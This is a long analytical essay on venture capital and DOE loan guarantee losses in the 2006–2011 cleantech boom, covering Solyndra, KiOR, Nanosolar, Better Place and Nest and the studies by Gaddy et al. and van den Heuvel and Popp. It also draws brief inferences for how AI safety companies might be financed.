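# The 2006 to 2011 Cleantech Venture Bust and Solyndra: Lessons for Funding AI Safety Companies

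## How venture funds and government loan guarantees make and lose money

Venture capital and government loan guarantees are two ways to pay for a young company's work before its customers do. A venture investor buys part of the company and hopes to sell that part later for much more. A government that guarantees a loan promises to repay the lender if the company does not. After 2005, both funded cleantech, meaning technology for producing, storing or saving energy with less pollution. Venture firms put over $25 billion into cleantech start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). In 2011, the solar manufacturer Solyndra went bankrupt owing more than $500 million that the US government had guaranteed.

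AI safety companies now raise venture capital too, and public loans could conceivably support them. Whether the cleantech losses hold a lesson for these companies depends on how far the same causes apply. No published study appears to compare the two fields, so any lesson has to be inferred from separate cases, starting with how each type of funding makes and loses money.

### A venture fund from start to finish

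A venture capital fund is usually a ten-year partnership. Outside investors, called limited partners, supply the money, and general partners run the fund and choose the companies. The general partners typically buy stakes in ten to twenty start-ups over the first five years and spend the other five getting the money out through exits, in which another firm buys the start-up or the start-up lists its shares on a stock market. If a company cannot exit within three to five years of a major funding round, the fund will probably write it off and stop investing in it.

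Start-ups raise this money in rounds. A seed round, usually under $1 million, pays for showing that an idea could work. Series A is the first large round and averages more than $7 million, according to *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy* (van den Heuvel and Popp, 2022). Series B, C and so on follow, and a late round can raise $100 million or more. Each round creates new shares, which reduces the fraction of the company that earlier investors own. An investor who buys 25% of a company at Series A, and doesn't invest in the next two rounds while new investors take 30% in each, ends up with about 12%. Companies often keep the exact figure private until they list, so Gaddy and colleagues used 12% as their central estimate of a Series A investor's stake at exit, with a range of 8% to 16%.

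Because a fund owns only that fraction of each company, its companies must together be worth much more than the amount it needs to return. Suppose a $100 million fund must return three times its money, or $300 million. If it holds 12% of each company at exit, those companies must be worth a total of $300 million ÷ 0.12, or $2.5 billion. With an 8% stake, the total rises to $3.75 billion.

Fees further raise the value a fund's companies must reach. General partners often charge 2% of committed capital each year and keep 20% of the profit once the outside investors have their capital back. For investors in a $100 million fund to triple their money after the 20% share, the fund must collect $350 million, which requires its companies to be worth about $2.9 billion in total. The annual fee, which can add up to $20 million over ten years, also reduces the money available to invest.

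The $2.5 billion will be spread unevenly across the fifteen companies. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, studied US start-ups that raised a first early-stage venture round between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and those accounted for roughly half of all gross returns. Many exits had no public price, so the figures rest partly on assumed values, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions. If the fund of fifteen follows the same pattern, about one company has to bring in $150 million, which at a 12% stake means an exit at $1.25 billion.

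A fund can do little, if anything, to avoid this by choosing companies better. One large and successful venture firm gave Kerr and colleagues the scores its partners had assigned to each company when they first invested. The correlation between score and eventual return was 0.1. Google looked like one more search engine in 1999, when Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million; by 2005 Sequoia had made 320 times its money. Investors who cannot identify such companies in advance look for ones that could, at least in principle, return ten to a hundred times their investment. A sound business that will probably double its investors' money is of little use to them. If the $100 million fund puts $6 million into such a business, it will probably get back $12 million of the $300 million it needs.

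Time matters as well as size. The return multiple, money returned divided by money invested, takes no account of how long the investor waited. Funds therefore also report an internal rate of return, the discount rate at which an investment's net present value comes to zero. For a single payment in and a single payment out it is the yearly growth rate:

internal rate of return = (return multiple)^(1/years) − 1

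An investment that triples in five years returns about 25% a year. If it takes ten years to triple, the return is under 12% a year, and if it takes fifteen, about 7.6%. A technology that succeeds slowly can therefore return too little for an ordinary venture fund. Money from investors who can wait longer, often 15 years or more, is usually called patient capital.

### Paying in stages

Given these odds, sensible investors don't provide all the money at the start. Kerr and colleagues illustrate why with a project that costs $110 to bring to market. It has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is $100 − $110 = −$10, and an investor should refuse it.

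Now suppose the project has a 10% chance of passing a test, and a 10% chance of success if it passes. The overall chance of success is still 1%. But after a pass, the expected value of investing is $1,000 − $110 = $890, and after a fail, the investor can stop, having paid only for the test. The option to invest after seeing the result is therefore worth 10% of $890, or $89, so any test that costs less than that gives the project a positive expected value.

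Each venture round funds a test of a particular doubt, such as whether the device works or whether anyone will buy it, and the investors then decide whether to continue. The method depends on cheap tests. By 2014, industry observers estimated that an internet company that would have cost $5 million to set up ten years earlier could start for under $50,000. In renewable energy, the test often requires building a factory, because only a large plant can show whether the process works at a price customers will pay. Simulation can sometimes replace construction, however. TerraPower, a nuclear start-up, used supercomputers to simulate a reactor that it would once have had to build for several billion dollars.

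Staging is risky for the company because it must go back to investors every year or two, and by then they may have lost interest in the whole field. Venture investors call this financing risk. It is greatest for experimental technologies that need many rounds of funding.

### Two valleys of death

At some stages, a company suits no investor well. The Breakthrough Institute, an Oakland think tank, distinguishes two such stages, an early "technological" valley of death and a later "commercialization" one, according to a summary by SJVCEO, a Californian clean energy organisation.

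The early valley lies between laboratory research and a working prototype. Research grants have run out, and venture investors want more evidence than the company can yet show. Eliza Beckerman-Lee, writing for a University of Chicago sustainability site, describes hardware start-ups that raise venture money at this point but spend most of it on research, leaving little for growth.

The later valley comes after the prototype works and before the first full-size plant is built. Bloomberg New Energy Finance's *Clean energy investment trends and the impact of domestic US policies* (2011), testimony to a US Senate committee, gave the standard account, which is that venture investors would accept the risk of such a plant but don't have enough money to fund it, and banks, which do, won't take the risk. Entrepreneurs have long said that banks would rather finance a company's second project than its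 first.

First commercial facilities have remained hard to finance since the cleantech boom. Elemental Impact surveyed about 100 climate investors and leaders for *FOAK and Beyond* (2025), where FOAK means "first of a kind", and 51% of the investors picked these facilities as the hardest stage to finance through 2026. Elemental funds such projects and polled people around its own event, so the figure reflects the opinions of people already committed to the field.

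Governments can provide funding at either valley. Small grants suit the early one. For the later one, Breakthrough Institute's *A Clean Energy Deployment Administration* proposed an independent government financing body with a range of tools. The US government was already using one tool, the loan guarantee.

### What a lender can gain and lose

Congress set up the Department of Energy's loan guarantee programme in 2005 to help new energy technologies into early commercial use. If the borrower defaults, the government pays the lender the guaranteed amount. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015), a review by Congress's audit office, describes two versions. In a partial guarantee, a private bank makes the loan, the government covers up to 80% of it, and the bank bears the rest of the risk. In a full guarantee, the lender is the Federal Financing Bank, a government corporation under the Treasury, so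 the government is in effect lending its own money. The department's Loan Programs Office, which ran the programme, is now the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation*.

A lender's payoff differs sharply from a venture fund's. The table compares $10 million lent for five years at 6% a year with $10 million spent on shares that make up 12% of the company at exit. In the first row, the company fails before any interest is due.

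| What happens to the company | Result of the loan | Result of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| It fails and leaves nothing | Loss of $10 million | Loss of $10 million |
| It sells for $50 million | Gain of $3 million | Loss of $4 million |
| It sells for $5 billion | Gain of $3 million | Gain of $590 million |

A lender can earn only interest on a loan but can lose the whole principal. One successful loan can't cover the losses from many failures, so the lender needs nearly every borrower to repay. Suppose it makes ten one-year loans of $100 million at 6%. Nine borrowers repay, bringing in $54 million of interest. The tenth defaults, and the lender sells what is left of the company for $40 million, which is called the recovery. The lender loses $60 million on that loan, more than it earned on the other nine. It therefore loses money when one borrower in ten defaults, whereas a venture fund can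 do well even if half its companies fail. A government that guarantees a private loan has even less to gain than a lender, because the bank collects the interest and the government collects only fees.

A public lender may accept an expected loss for the sake of a public benefit, but US law requires it to estimate that loss in advance. The credit subsidy cost of a loan is the present value of what the government expects to pay out over the loan's life, minus the present value of what it expects to get back, excluding administrative costs. If the borrower on one of the $100 million loans has a 20% chance of default, with the same $40 million recovery, the government expects to get back 0.8 × $106 million + 0.2 × $40 million = $92.8 million in a year. If the Treasury borrows at 4%, that is worth $89.2 million today, so the credit subsidy cost is $10.8 million.

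The chance of default is the hard number to estimate. The department's staff assess the technology, the borrower's finances, the market and the construction risks, assign a credit rating, and look up the historical default rate for that rating. In GAO's example, a 25-year loan in its tenth year has an 11% chance of default if rated BB+ and 60% if rated CCC. The historical data come from corporate bonds, which are at best a rough guide to a kind of factory that nobody has built before. The department revises each estimate every year, and the Treasury covers any increase in the expected cost. Nobody knows the final cost until the loan ends.

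Under section 1703, the permanent part of the programme, the borrower generally pays the initial subsidy cost, so the riskiest companies pay the most. Taxpayers paid it under section 1705, a temporary part that Congress added in 2009. Congress set aside $2.5 billion, which the department expected to support about $18 billion of guarantees. That is roughly 14 cents of expected loss for each dollar guaranteed, so the budget allowed for some defaults from the start.

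Analysts also disagree about whether the official method understates the cost. It discounts future repayments at the Treasury's borrowing rate, though defaults cluster in bad economic times and a private lender would charge extra for that risk. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares estimates for Congress, prefers a "fair-value" measure that includes this charge. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* puts the cost of new federal loans and guarantees to businesses at $0.2 billion on the official basis and $19.0 billion at fair value. The Department of Energy's direct loans for innovative technologies account for $7.1 billion of the fair-value cost.

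### Benefits that buyers do not pay for

Both instruments are paid back from what customers are willing to spend, and better financing does not fix weak demand for clean energy. Electricity from a solar panel is the same to the user as electricity from coal, and the benefits of cleaner air and slower warming go mostly to other people, who don't pay for them. Van den Heuvel and Popp argue that this made demand for clean energy too low. A market left alone will then supply less of it than the total benefit would justify.

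AI safety may have the same problem, though this is an inference. Much depends on what a company sells. An AI security company protects AI systems against attack, data leaks and misuse, and its customers are mostly businesses that use AI. An insurer, for example, has good reason to pay for software that stops outsiders from tricking its claims chatbot into revealing medical records, because the software protects the insurer itself.

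An AI safety company's main product is meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to check whether they do. The company may do interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, or it may independently test developers' models. Suppose such a test costs $10 million. It is worth $4 million to the developer, in bugs found and embarrassment avoided, and $50 million to everyone else, through a smaller chance of a serious accident. The developer will not buy it, although the total benefit is more than five times the cost.

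The two kinds of company overlap. A developer gains commercially from a model that does what it should, so part of the benefit of safety work is private, and preventing a data leak can protect people who never dealt with the company holding the data. It makes more sense to ask how much of the benefit each company's customers keep.

When a company's work benefits people who don't pay for it, a tax, a rule or a public purchase can create paying customers. Economists call this demand-side policy, and the usual example from energy is a price on carbon. In AI, a law requiring models to be tested might do the same. Without such a policy, a venture fund can pay for the work for some years but will struggle to sell its stake at a high price. A loan doesn't create customers either, and the company has to repay it by a set date.

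## What venture investors lost on cleantech companies, 2006 to 2011

Venture investors who entered cleantech in 2006 expected plenty of customers because competing fuels were getting more expensive. US petrol prices roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2008, according to Gaddy and colleagues, and higher natural gas prices pushed up electricity prices by 38% between 2002 and 2008. Goldman Sachs forecast oil at $200 a barrel. If fuel prices kept rising, people would buy solar panels and biofuels because they were cheaper, whatever they thought about the climate.

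Government support made cleantech more attractive to investors. Congress passed tax credits for solar and wind power in 2005, and Germany paid generous incentives throughout the decade. Investors also seemed able to sell their stakes through stock market listings. Three solar companies, Q-Cells, SunPower and Suntech, listed in late 2005 at values above $100 million, and First Solar followed a year later with a billion-dollar listing. These listings were less encouraging than they looked, because some of the companies were old. SunPower dated from 1984 and First Solar from 1990. Kenney and Hargadon calculated in *Venture Capital and Clean Technology* that the successful solar companies had taken about two decades on average to list, twice the life of a venture fund.

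Cleantech start-ups raised $1.75 billion of venture money in 2006 and more than $5 billion in 2008. According to Baran's *Climate Tech's Evolution* (2023), much of it came from generalist firms that did not fully understand the technical risks or how much money and time the companies would need.

The financial crisis of 2008 made it hard to raise money for factories. Fracking brought down the price of natural gas, and with it the price that clean electricity had to beat. China's share of world solar panel production rose from 6% in 2006 to more than 50% in 2011, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *Eight lessons from the first climate tech boom and bust* (2022), and panel prices plunged.

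Investors cut funding for new companies first. Nearly 120 cleantech companies raised a first major round in 2008 and fewer than 30 did in 2009, according to Clean Energy Trust's *Silicon Valley, Cleantech Don't Mix*, Benjamin Gaddy's own summary of the research. Total venture investment in cleantech fell more slowly, to about $2 billion in 2013. Brookings' *Cleantech venture capital* found that the remaining investment went to fewer technologies and to firms that were more mature.

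### How Gaddy and colleagues measured the returns

Gaddy and colleagues studied these years from the perspective of a Series A investor. Using CrunchBase, a database of start-up funding, they identified cleantech, software and medical technology companies that had raised a Series A round between 2006 and 2011, and followed them to the end of 2014. Companies in the three sectors had raised similar amounts at similar ages, so investors had presumably expected similar results. The work first appeared as an MIT working paper. Timothy Jones and Libby Wayman replaced Francis O'Sullivan as co-authors in the 2017 journal version.

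For each company, they multiplied its value at exit by the assumed 12% stake and divided the result by the size of the Series A round. A $10 million round in a company that later sells for $200 million returns 2.4 times the money. The same round would return 1.6 times with an 8% stake and 3.2 times with a 16% stake.

About 90% of the companies had neither exited nor closed, so Gaddy and colleagues treated any of these that had raised nothing for three years as failed and valued it at zero. They chose three years because more than 80% of the companies that exited or raised another round did so within that time. They left out the rest, which had raised money more recently, because their outcomes were not yet known.

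They assumed that when a buyer did not disclose the price, the Series A investors got exactly their money back, with a range from nothing to twice the investment. Investors tend to advertise good sales, so an undisclosed price usually indicates a poor one. They valued companies that went public at their initial offering price.

### What each kind of company returned

More than 90% of the cleantech companies funded after 2007 failed to return their Series A money. That is not far above the 80% to 90% failure rate that, according to Gaddy and colleagues, venture investors normally expect at this stage. But in most kinds of cleantech, the gains from the few successes fell far short of covering the losses from the failures.

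| Type of company | Examples of the work | Returned per dollar of Series A money |
|---|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | Thin-film solar cells, biofuels, battery materials | About 17 cents |
| Hardware integration | Electric cars and charging networks built from existing parts | 5 cents |
| Software | Smart thermostats, analysis of energy use | About $3.50 |
| Deployment finance | Raising money to build solar farms with proven technology | 25 cents |
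| Other | Recycling, energy audits, consulting | 20 cents |

Investors lost the most money on companies developing new materials and processes, over $600 million of Series A investment, and lost another $500 million on hardware integration companies. The poor result for deployment finance companies is harder to explain by technical risk, because they were building projects with equipment that already worked.

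Cleantech companies funded in 2010 returned 45% a year overall, but lost 23% a year if Nest Labs is excluded. Nest sold a thermostat that regulates a home's temperature by itself. In January 2014, less than four years after Nest started, Google agreed to buy it for $3.2 billion in cash (Primack, 2014, *Google buying Nest Labs for $3.2 billion*).

The size of that swing follows from the same calculation. StrictlyVC's *January 14, 2014* (2014) put Nest's Series A round at $4 million. A 12% stake in a $3.2 billion company is worth $384 million, or 96 times that investment. As a hypothetical example, if the year's other cleantech companies had raised $90 million and returned 35 cents on the dollar after four years, they would have lost about 23% a year. Adding Nest would bring the total to about $416 million returned on $94 million invested, which is 4.4 times the money, or a gain of 45% a year.

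Nest also gives a rough check on the 12% assumption. Kleiner Perkins invested around $20 million in its Series A and B rounds and reportedly made about 20 times its money, and Shasta Ventures, another early investor, received around $200 million, according to Greentech Media's *The Best Reactions to Google's Acquisition of Nest*. The two firms' shares from two rounds therefore brought in about $600 million, or 19% of the sale price, so 12% for the Series A round alone is plausible.

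Gaddy and colleagues counted Nest as a cleantech company but said they could easily have put it with the software companies.

Cleantech did produce some large successes. A portfolio of the ten cleantech companies with the biggest exits would have returned 8.6 times its Series A money, compared with 11.6 times for software and 4.2 times for medicine. Gaddy and colleagues still conclude that an investor with perfect foresight would have avoided cleantech, because the best medical exits were larger in dollars and the venture firm would have earned 20% less from cleantech. An outside investor in the fund, who cares about the multiple, might reasonably have chosen cleantech over medicine.

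### Why new energy technology suited venture funds badly

Gaddy and colleagues accept that the financial crisis, cheap gas and Chinese panels did harm, but they argue that most of the companies failed for other reasons, citing the wide gap in results between types of company. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. The same outside events could have produced much the same ranking, because they did not affect every type equally. Companies making solar panels had to compete with Chinese factories, for example, while those selling thermostats did not.

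Their explanation is that companies developing new energy science needed more time and money than a ten-year fund could provide, and then had to sell their products at commodity prices to customers who would not pay extra. Clean Energy Trust says that a breakthrough material, such as one for a new kind of solar panel, can take 20 to 30 years to develop. Kenney and Hargadon give the example of a biofuel process that costs $25 million to develop and another $250 million to put into a production plant. A second plant costs about as much as the first, so the company's need for capital grows roughly in proportion to its sales. Software companies can add customers far more cheaply.

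Low margins made this worse. Jigar Shah, who founded the solar company SunEdison, argued in a reply published by Unreasonable Group that most of these companies kept less than 30% of their revenue after paying the direct costs of what they sold. They couldn't pay for fast growth out of sales and had to keep raising money from investors.

Nanosolar is a good example of these problems. It printed solar cells on foil with an ink of copper, indium, gallium and selenium instead of using silicon. Between 2002 and 2013 it raised more than $400 million and made less than 50 megawatts of panels, according to Greentech Media's *Nanosolar, Thin-Film Solar Hype Firm, Officially Dead*. That is over $8 of investment per watt. People close to the company told Greentech Media that it had moved from prototype to production without enough reliability testing. Meanwhile, silicon panels kept getting cheaper,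 and BuildingGreen reported that Nanosolar's panels could no longer compete on cost. Its valuation fell from $2.1 billion to $50 million before its equipment went to auction.

KiOR, which turned wood chips into fuel, needed a full-size plant to find out whether its process would be profitable. It told investors that it could get 67 gallons of fuel from a ton of wood, and it expected to produce fuel for $1.80 a gallon at that yield. In June 2011 it raised $150 million by going public. It spent more than $215 million buying and converting a paper mill in Mississippi. *A Biofuel Dream Gone Bad* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) found that KiOR's plants routinely got between 20 and 40 gallons a ton. By the time it went bankrupt in November 2014, KiOR had spent over $600 million and earned $2.3 million in revenue.

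The plant was an expensive test, and KiOR already had cheaper evidence from its internal tests. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2016), charged that the 67-gallon figure relied on undisclosed assumptions about technology still in development, and that internal test results without those assumptions were 18% to 30% lower. KiOR and its former chief executive settled without admitting or denying the charges. Fehrenbacher also describes a staff with many researchers and too few people who had run energy plants. A more patient investor would have faced the same technical and staffing problems.

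Better Place fits the explanation less well. It planned to sell electric cars and run stations where drivers could swap an empty battery for a full one in minutes. The company raised about $850 million, built several dozen stations in Israel, and announced its liquidation in May 2013 with only about 1,000 of its cars on the road (Federman, 2013, *Trailblazing Israeli electric car company to close*). The car cost roughly $32,000, about the same as other saloons in Israel, and drivers then paid between $300 and more than $500 a month depending on mileage. The savings were too small to overcome buyers' worries about the car's range of about 100 miles.

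Better Place used existing technology, and its backers included General Electric, HSBC and the European Investment Bank, none of which had to sell within ten years. Too few people wanted the product at that price. The case fits the rival explanation, that cleantech had too few customers, at least as well. Clean Energy Trust itself warns that replacing venture money with patient capital would not be enough.

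### The shortage of buyers for cleantech companies

Slow and costly development cannot fully explain the losses, because drug start-ups face it too and performed better. Gaddy and colleagues think drug start-ups did better because of who buys them. A large drug company will often buy a start-up after its drug has passed an important stage of testing but before regulators approve it. The venture investors get their money back then, and the buyer pays for the remaining work.

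Energy start-ups had few such buyers. Utilities and industrial companies disliked risky purchases, and when they invested, they would not pay extra for possible growth. Some large energy companies were leaving the field. Shell announced in 2009 that it would stop investing in wind and solar, and BP left the solar business in 2011.

Kenney and Hargadon add that a drug patent protects its owner from competition, so a large company will pay an enormous sum for it. Most clean energy technologies have no comparable protection, because a new way to make electricity still has to compete with every other way.

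The figures behind this argument show only a small difference. Fewer than 4% of the cleantech companies sold on favourable terms, compared with 6% of the medical ones, or two or three more sales per 100 start-ups. Varun Sivaram, a co-author of the study, described the gap more strongly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the Silicon Valley Model Failed Cleantech*, saying biomedical start-ups were twice as likely to find a buyer. A few sales can matter a lot when one company in fifteen may supply half of a fund's returns. But the percentages do not show whether energy companies were unwilling to buy good start-ups or whether there were few good ones to buy.

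KiOR's history suggests that investors sometimes turned down help from large companies. Its co-founder, Paul O'Connor, had considered licensing the process to an oil company, but by his account the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla wanted KiOR to produce fuel itself. O'Connor gave up a research agreement with the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and stopped technical discussions with Chevron. Licensing would have offered a smaller potential return, but an oil company could have paid for the plants.

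### How reliable the figures are

The study leaves out most companies in the three sectors because only about 23% had disclosed a Series A round, and it is hard to tell which way this skews the results. Some of the yearly samples are also tiny. The 2006 group has ten cleantech companies, two of which returned their investors' money, so one more success would have cut the failure rate from 80% to 70%.

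The three-year rule probably overstates losses in the later years. A company that raised a Series A round in 2011 and another round in 2013 counted as "live" and was left out of the sample, while one that raised nothing after its 2011 Series A was included at a value of zero. The same rule applied to software and medicine, which makes the comparison fairer, but slow-growing energy companies may have needed more time to show what they were worth. Gaddy and colleagues acknowledge that the live cleantech companies might do better than the earlier ones.

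Valuing companies at their listing price has the opposite effect. Opower, which analysed household energy use for utilities, is one of the study's successful software companies. It went public at $19 a share in April 2014 (Goodwin Procter, 2014). That valued the company at about $1.05 billion, based on i3 Connect's figure of $993 million at $18 a share. Two years later, Oracle bought it for $10.30 a share, or about $532 million after subtracting Opower's cash (Oracle, 2016).

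Early investors often cannot sell until 180 days after a listing, and some hold for much longer. On the 12% assumption, the Opower stake was worth about $126 million at the listing and $64 million at the price Oracle paid. The biofuel results have the same problem. Amyris listed at over $17 a share and was trading at less than a tenth of that by 2016, and KiOR's shares lost 90% of their listing price. Gaddy and colleagues acknowledge that their biofuel figures may be too favourable.

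The choice of years also affects the study's results. Tesla raised its $7.5 million Series A round in 2004, so the study excludes it. A 12% stake was worth $192 million when Tesla listed in 2010 at a value of $1.6 billion, about 26 times the Series A investment. That would have offset about a sixth of the $1.1 billion lost on new materials and hardware. The study also leaves out some failures. Nanosolar almost certainly raised its first venture round before 2006, since one of its venture backers had sold its shares by 2005.

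None of these results directly measures how much of the $25 billion investors lost. That total covers every round of funding, while the study's method covers only Series A investors, who supplied a small part of the money. Clean Energy Trust puts first rounds at $123 million in 2006 and nearly $1 billion in 2008, when total cleantech venture investment was over $5 billion. Investors who joined in later rounds paid different prices and may have had first claim on whatever money was left. The claim that investors lost more than half of the $25 billion is therefore less certain than the finding that most Series A investments did badly.

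Records from the investment funds point to smaller losses. Baran, who works for the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, also estimates that investors put about $25 billion into cleantech between 2006 and 2011, and says that nearly half was "lost or impaired". Impaired investments are normally in companies now worth less than investors paid, so some of that money may come back. The share lost was highest for 2007, at 42%, compared with 13% that year across private equity and venture capital as a whole.

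Cambridge Associates' *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics* (2026) follows the investments to the end of 2025, which gives slow companies another eleven years to succeed. The table covers companies that funds first backed between 2005 and 2009. The rows overlap because one set divides the companies by stage and the other covers two industries. Total value includes the estimated worth of shares the funds still hold.

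| Companies first funded 2005 to 2009 | Invested | Paid out per dollar | Total value per dollar | Yearly return before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $19.8 billion | $1.10 | $1.20 | 3.7% |
| Early stage | $6.2 billion | $0.60 | $0.70 | −3.2% |
| Late stage | $13.5 billion | $1.40 | $1.40 | 8.6% |
| Renewable power manufacturing | $5.5 billion | $0.50 | $0.60 | −9.0% |
| Energy optimisation (efficiency, storage, smart grids, electric transport) | $4.3 billion | $1.90 | $2.10 | 14.8% |

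On these figures, early-stage investors lost about 30% of their money before fees. The total shows a small gain because it includes private equity and infrastructure funds, which often financed proven technology. Primack (2013) used an early version of the same data in *Just how bad were clean-tech investments?* to argue that the famous failures were exceptions. Twelve more years of results have not supported that claim for early-stage companies.

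Unlike the study, the fund records don't rely on guesses about ownership or sale prices, but they are incomplete. Cambridge Associates estimated in a 2017 fact sheet that the database covered only 20% to 40% of private cleantech investment, and the funds in it may not be typical. Both sources show that early investors lost money and that companies making new energy products did worst. The fund records provide weaker evidence of a loss of more than half.

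Early-stage cleantech later recovered. By the end of 2025, companies that funds first backed between 2010 and 2014 were worth 1.7 times the money invested in them. By then, however, venture firms had moved much of their new investment from hardware and materials into software. Renewable power manufacturers first funded between 2010 and 2014, at any stage, had returned only 30 cents on the dollar.

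## Whether capital or customers were missing: the 2010 climate bill and later long-term funds

Two explanations of the cleantech losses lead to opposite advice. Patient capital would have saved some of the start-ups if they failed because venture funds ran out of money or time. But if too few people would pay for their products, more money would only have delayed the failures and increased the losses.

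Gaddy and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation, while van den Heuvel and Popp argue for the second. Van den Heuvel and Popp's study appeared as a working paper in 2022 and in the journal *Energy Economics* in 2023. It covers 149,358 US companies launched between 2000 and 2020. About 135,000 were in information and communications technology (ICT), 9,300 in biotech and 5,200 in clean energy or electric vehicles. The data run to May 2021, more than six years after Gaddy and colleagues' data end.

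### Whether clean energy companies lacked money

If clean energy companies failed because they needed a lot of capital, then biotech companies, which also need a lot, should have done badly too, and clean energy companies that need little should have done well. To check this, van den Heuvel and Popp separated "digital" energy companies, such as makers of smart sensors or battery software, from the rest.

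The table gives the average amount companies raised between their Series A and exit. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more likely a company with a Series A was to exit than a company without one.

| Type of company | Raised after Series A | Launched 2003 to 2009 | Launched 2010 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-digital clean energy | $94 million | 11 points | 3 points (not significant) |
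| Digital clean energy | $50 million | 44 points | 12 points (not significant) |
| ICT | $50 million | 42 points | 36 points |
| Biotech | $80 million | 21 points | 36 points |

Venture investors kept backing biotech companies, even though they raised nearly as much money as non-digital energy companies. Digital energy companies needed only about half as much and at first did well, but the good returns that Gaddy and colleagues found for cleantech software did not last. Digital energy companies that raised a Series A up to 2013 were about as likely to exit as ICT companies. The exit rate for those that raised one after 2014 fell to the low level of other clean energy companies. The share that raised a Series A also fell, from about 25% of those launched in 2011 to little more than 5% of those launched in 2016 and 2017.

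The last two columns come from a second test. If a hundred clean energy start-ups deserve money and investors have enough for only ten, they will pick the ten best, which should then do much better than the other ninety. A shortage of capital should therefore produce an unusually large gap between companies with and without a Series A. Van den Heuvel and Popp found an unusually small gap. Among clean energy companies launched after 2009, they could not reliably distinguish the exit rates of those with venture money from the exit rates of those without it.

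These results are evidence against a shortage of Series A money, but much weaker evidence against a shortage of money for first plants. If investors will pay for a prototype but nobody will pay for the factory, companies that raised a Series A fail like those that didn't, and the gap between the two groups shrinks. The average amounts raised have a similar weakness. They cover only companies that exited, 78 of them in non-digital energy, so they leave out any company that closed because it could not raise $250 million for a plant. The biotech figure also leaves out what a large drug company spends on a start-up's product after buying the start-up, which may be most of the cost.

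### The 2010 election as a natural experiment

Van den Heuvel and Popp then looked for direct evidence that customers mattered. They used an event in the US Senate that changed the expected demand for clean energy without changing the start-ups themselves.

In 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped national carbon emissions and made polluters hold tradable permits. Suppose coal power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and a start-up's clean power costs $60. A coal plant emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a permit price of $15 a tonne would raise the cost of coal power to $65. The start-up could then undercut coal and win customers without receiving any money from the government.

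The bill still had to pass the Senate, where Democrats had just enough seats to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote. Senator Ted Kennedy, a Democrat, died in August 2009, and in January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won the special election for Kennedy's seat. His win gave Republicans the 41 votes they needed to block the bill.

If investors cared about future demand, they should have backed fewer clean energy start-ups after the election. They should also have become choosier, so the start-ups they backed just after the election should have done better than those they backed just before it.

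The first prediction held. Clean energy companies' share of start-ups raising a first Series A fell by about a quarter, from 4.9% in the nine months before the election to 3.7% in the nine months after. The test covers only 34 clean energy start-ups, so if the total number of deals was the same in both periods, investors backed about 19 of them before the election and 15 after.

For the second prediction, van den Heuvel and Popp had to allow for changes in the wider economy. They used ICT start-ups as a comparison group, since a climate bill should hardly affect them, and calculated a difference in differences:

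effect = (clean energy before − clean energy after) − (ICT before − ICT after)

Here "before" and "after" refer to when a start-up raised its first Series A. A negative result means clean energy start-ups from before the election did worse than the ICT trend would predict. The dividing line is 14 January, five days before the vote, because Brown led most polls from then on. The study leaves out the first days of January, when investors may already have suspected the result. It also leaves out electric vehicle and most energy efficiency companies, which depended less on the bill. The calculation uses two windows, of about six and about nine months on each side of the election.

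| What happened to the start-up | Effect, six-month window | Effect, nine-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a Series B or C | −42 points | −25 points (not significant) |
| Exited | −5 points (not significant) | +16 points (not significant) |
| Returned at least five times its Series A money | −9 points (weakly significant) | −11 points |

The largest effect was on follow-on funding, but it was statistically significant only in the shorter window. The sample has so few companies that a handful of different outcomes could change this result. The election had no clear effect on whether companies exited.

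Returns on Series A money also look worse for the start-ups from before the election, in both windows. But van den Heuvel and Popp had an actual value for only three of the eleven clean energy start-ups that exited. They left the other eight out of the average returns and assumed that none of them had returned five times the money.

The comparison group also weakens the study's result on returns. On its logarithmic measure of returns, clean energy start-ups from the six months before the election scored 0.17 lower than those from the six months after, while ICT start-ups from before the election scored 0.33 higher than later ones. The estimated effect is −0.17 − 0.33 = −0.50, and about two-thirds of it comes from the ICT companies. This estimate is valid if clean energy would otherwise have followed the ICT trend, but ICT start-ups from late 2009 may have done well for reasons unrelated to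 energy. The follow-on funding result does not have this weakness because nearly all of that difference comes from the clean energy companies.

The experiment gives fair evidence that investors respond to expected demand. However, only the timing connects the change to the election, and the Copenhagen climate summit had failed a few weeks earlier. Investors who have less money for a field, for whatever reason, will also back fewer and better companies. Even a perfect version of this test would not show how many of the failed companies would have survived if the bill had passed.

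### Where more customers would not be enough

Some cleantech companies failed while demand for their type of product was growing. Germany's incentives created many buyers for solar panels during the boom, but Chinese factories won most of the new business. SunPower, whose 2005 stock market listing had helped encourage investors, filed for bankruptcy in August 2024 while US solar installations were breaking records (Wesoff, 2024, *The cleantech companies that didn’t make it through 2024*). A carbon price helps every low-carbon producer, including a start-up's cheaper competitors.

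Van den Heuvel and Popp accept this point and treat it as a second cause of the losses. An ICT company can become hard to displace because users want to be where other users are or find switching a nuisance. A company selling electricity has no such protection, however strong demand is. In their data, very large successes were rarer in clean energy, where about 1.6% of companies with a Series A returned at least ten times that money, compared with 2.1% in ICT and 2.6% in biotech.

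That gap of half a percentage point amounts to only two or three companies, because about 500 clean energy and electric vehicle companies in the sample had raised a Series A. The difference is much clearer among the highest returns. The best clean energy result was Opower, which returned 56 times the Series A money, while 36 digital companies and three biotech companies returned more than 100 times. Facebook returned 832 times. The clean energy figure evidently leaves out Nest, but even Nest returned less than 100 times, at 96.

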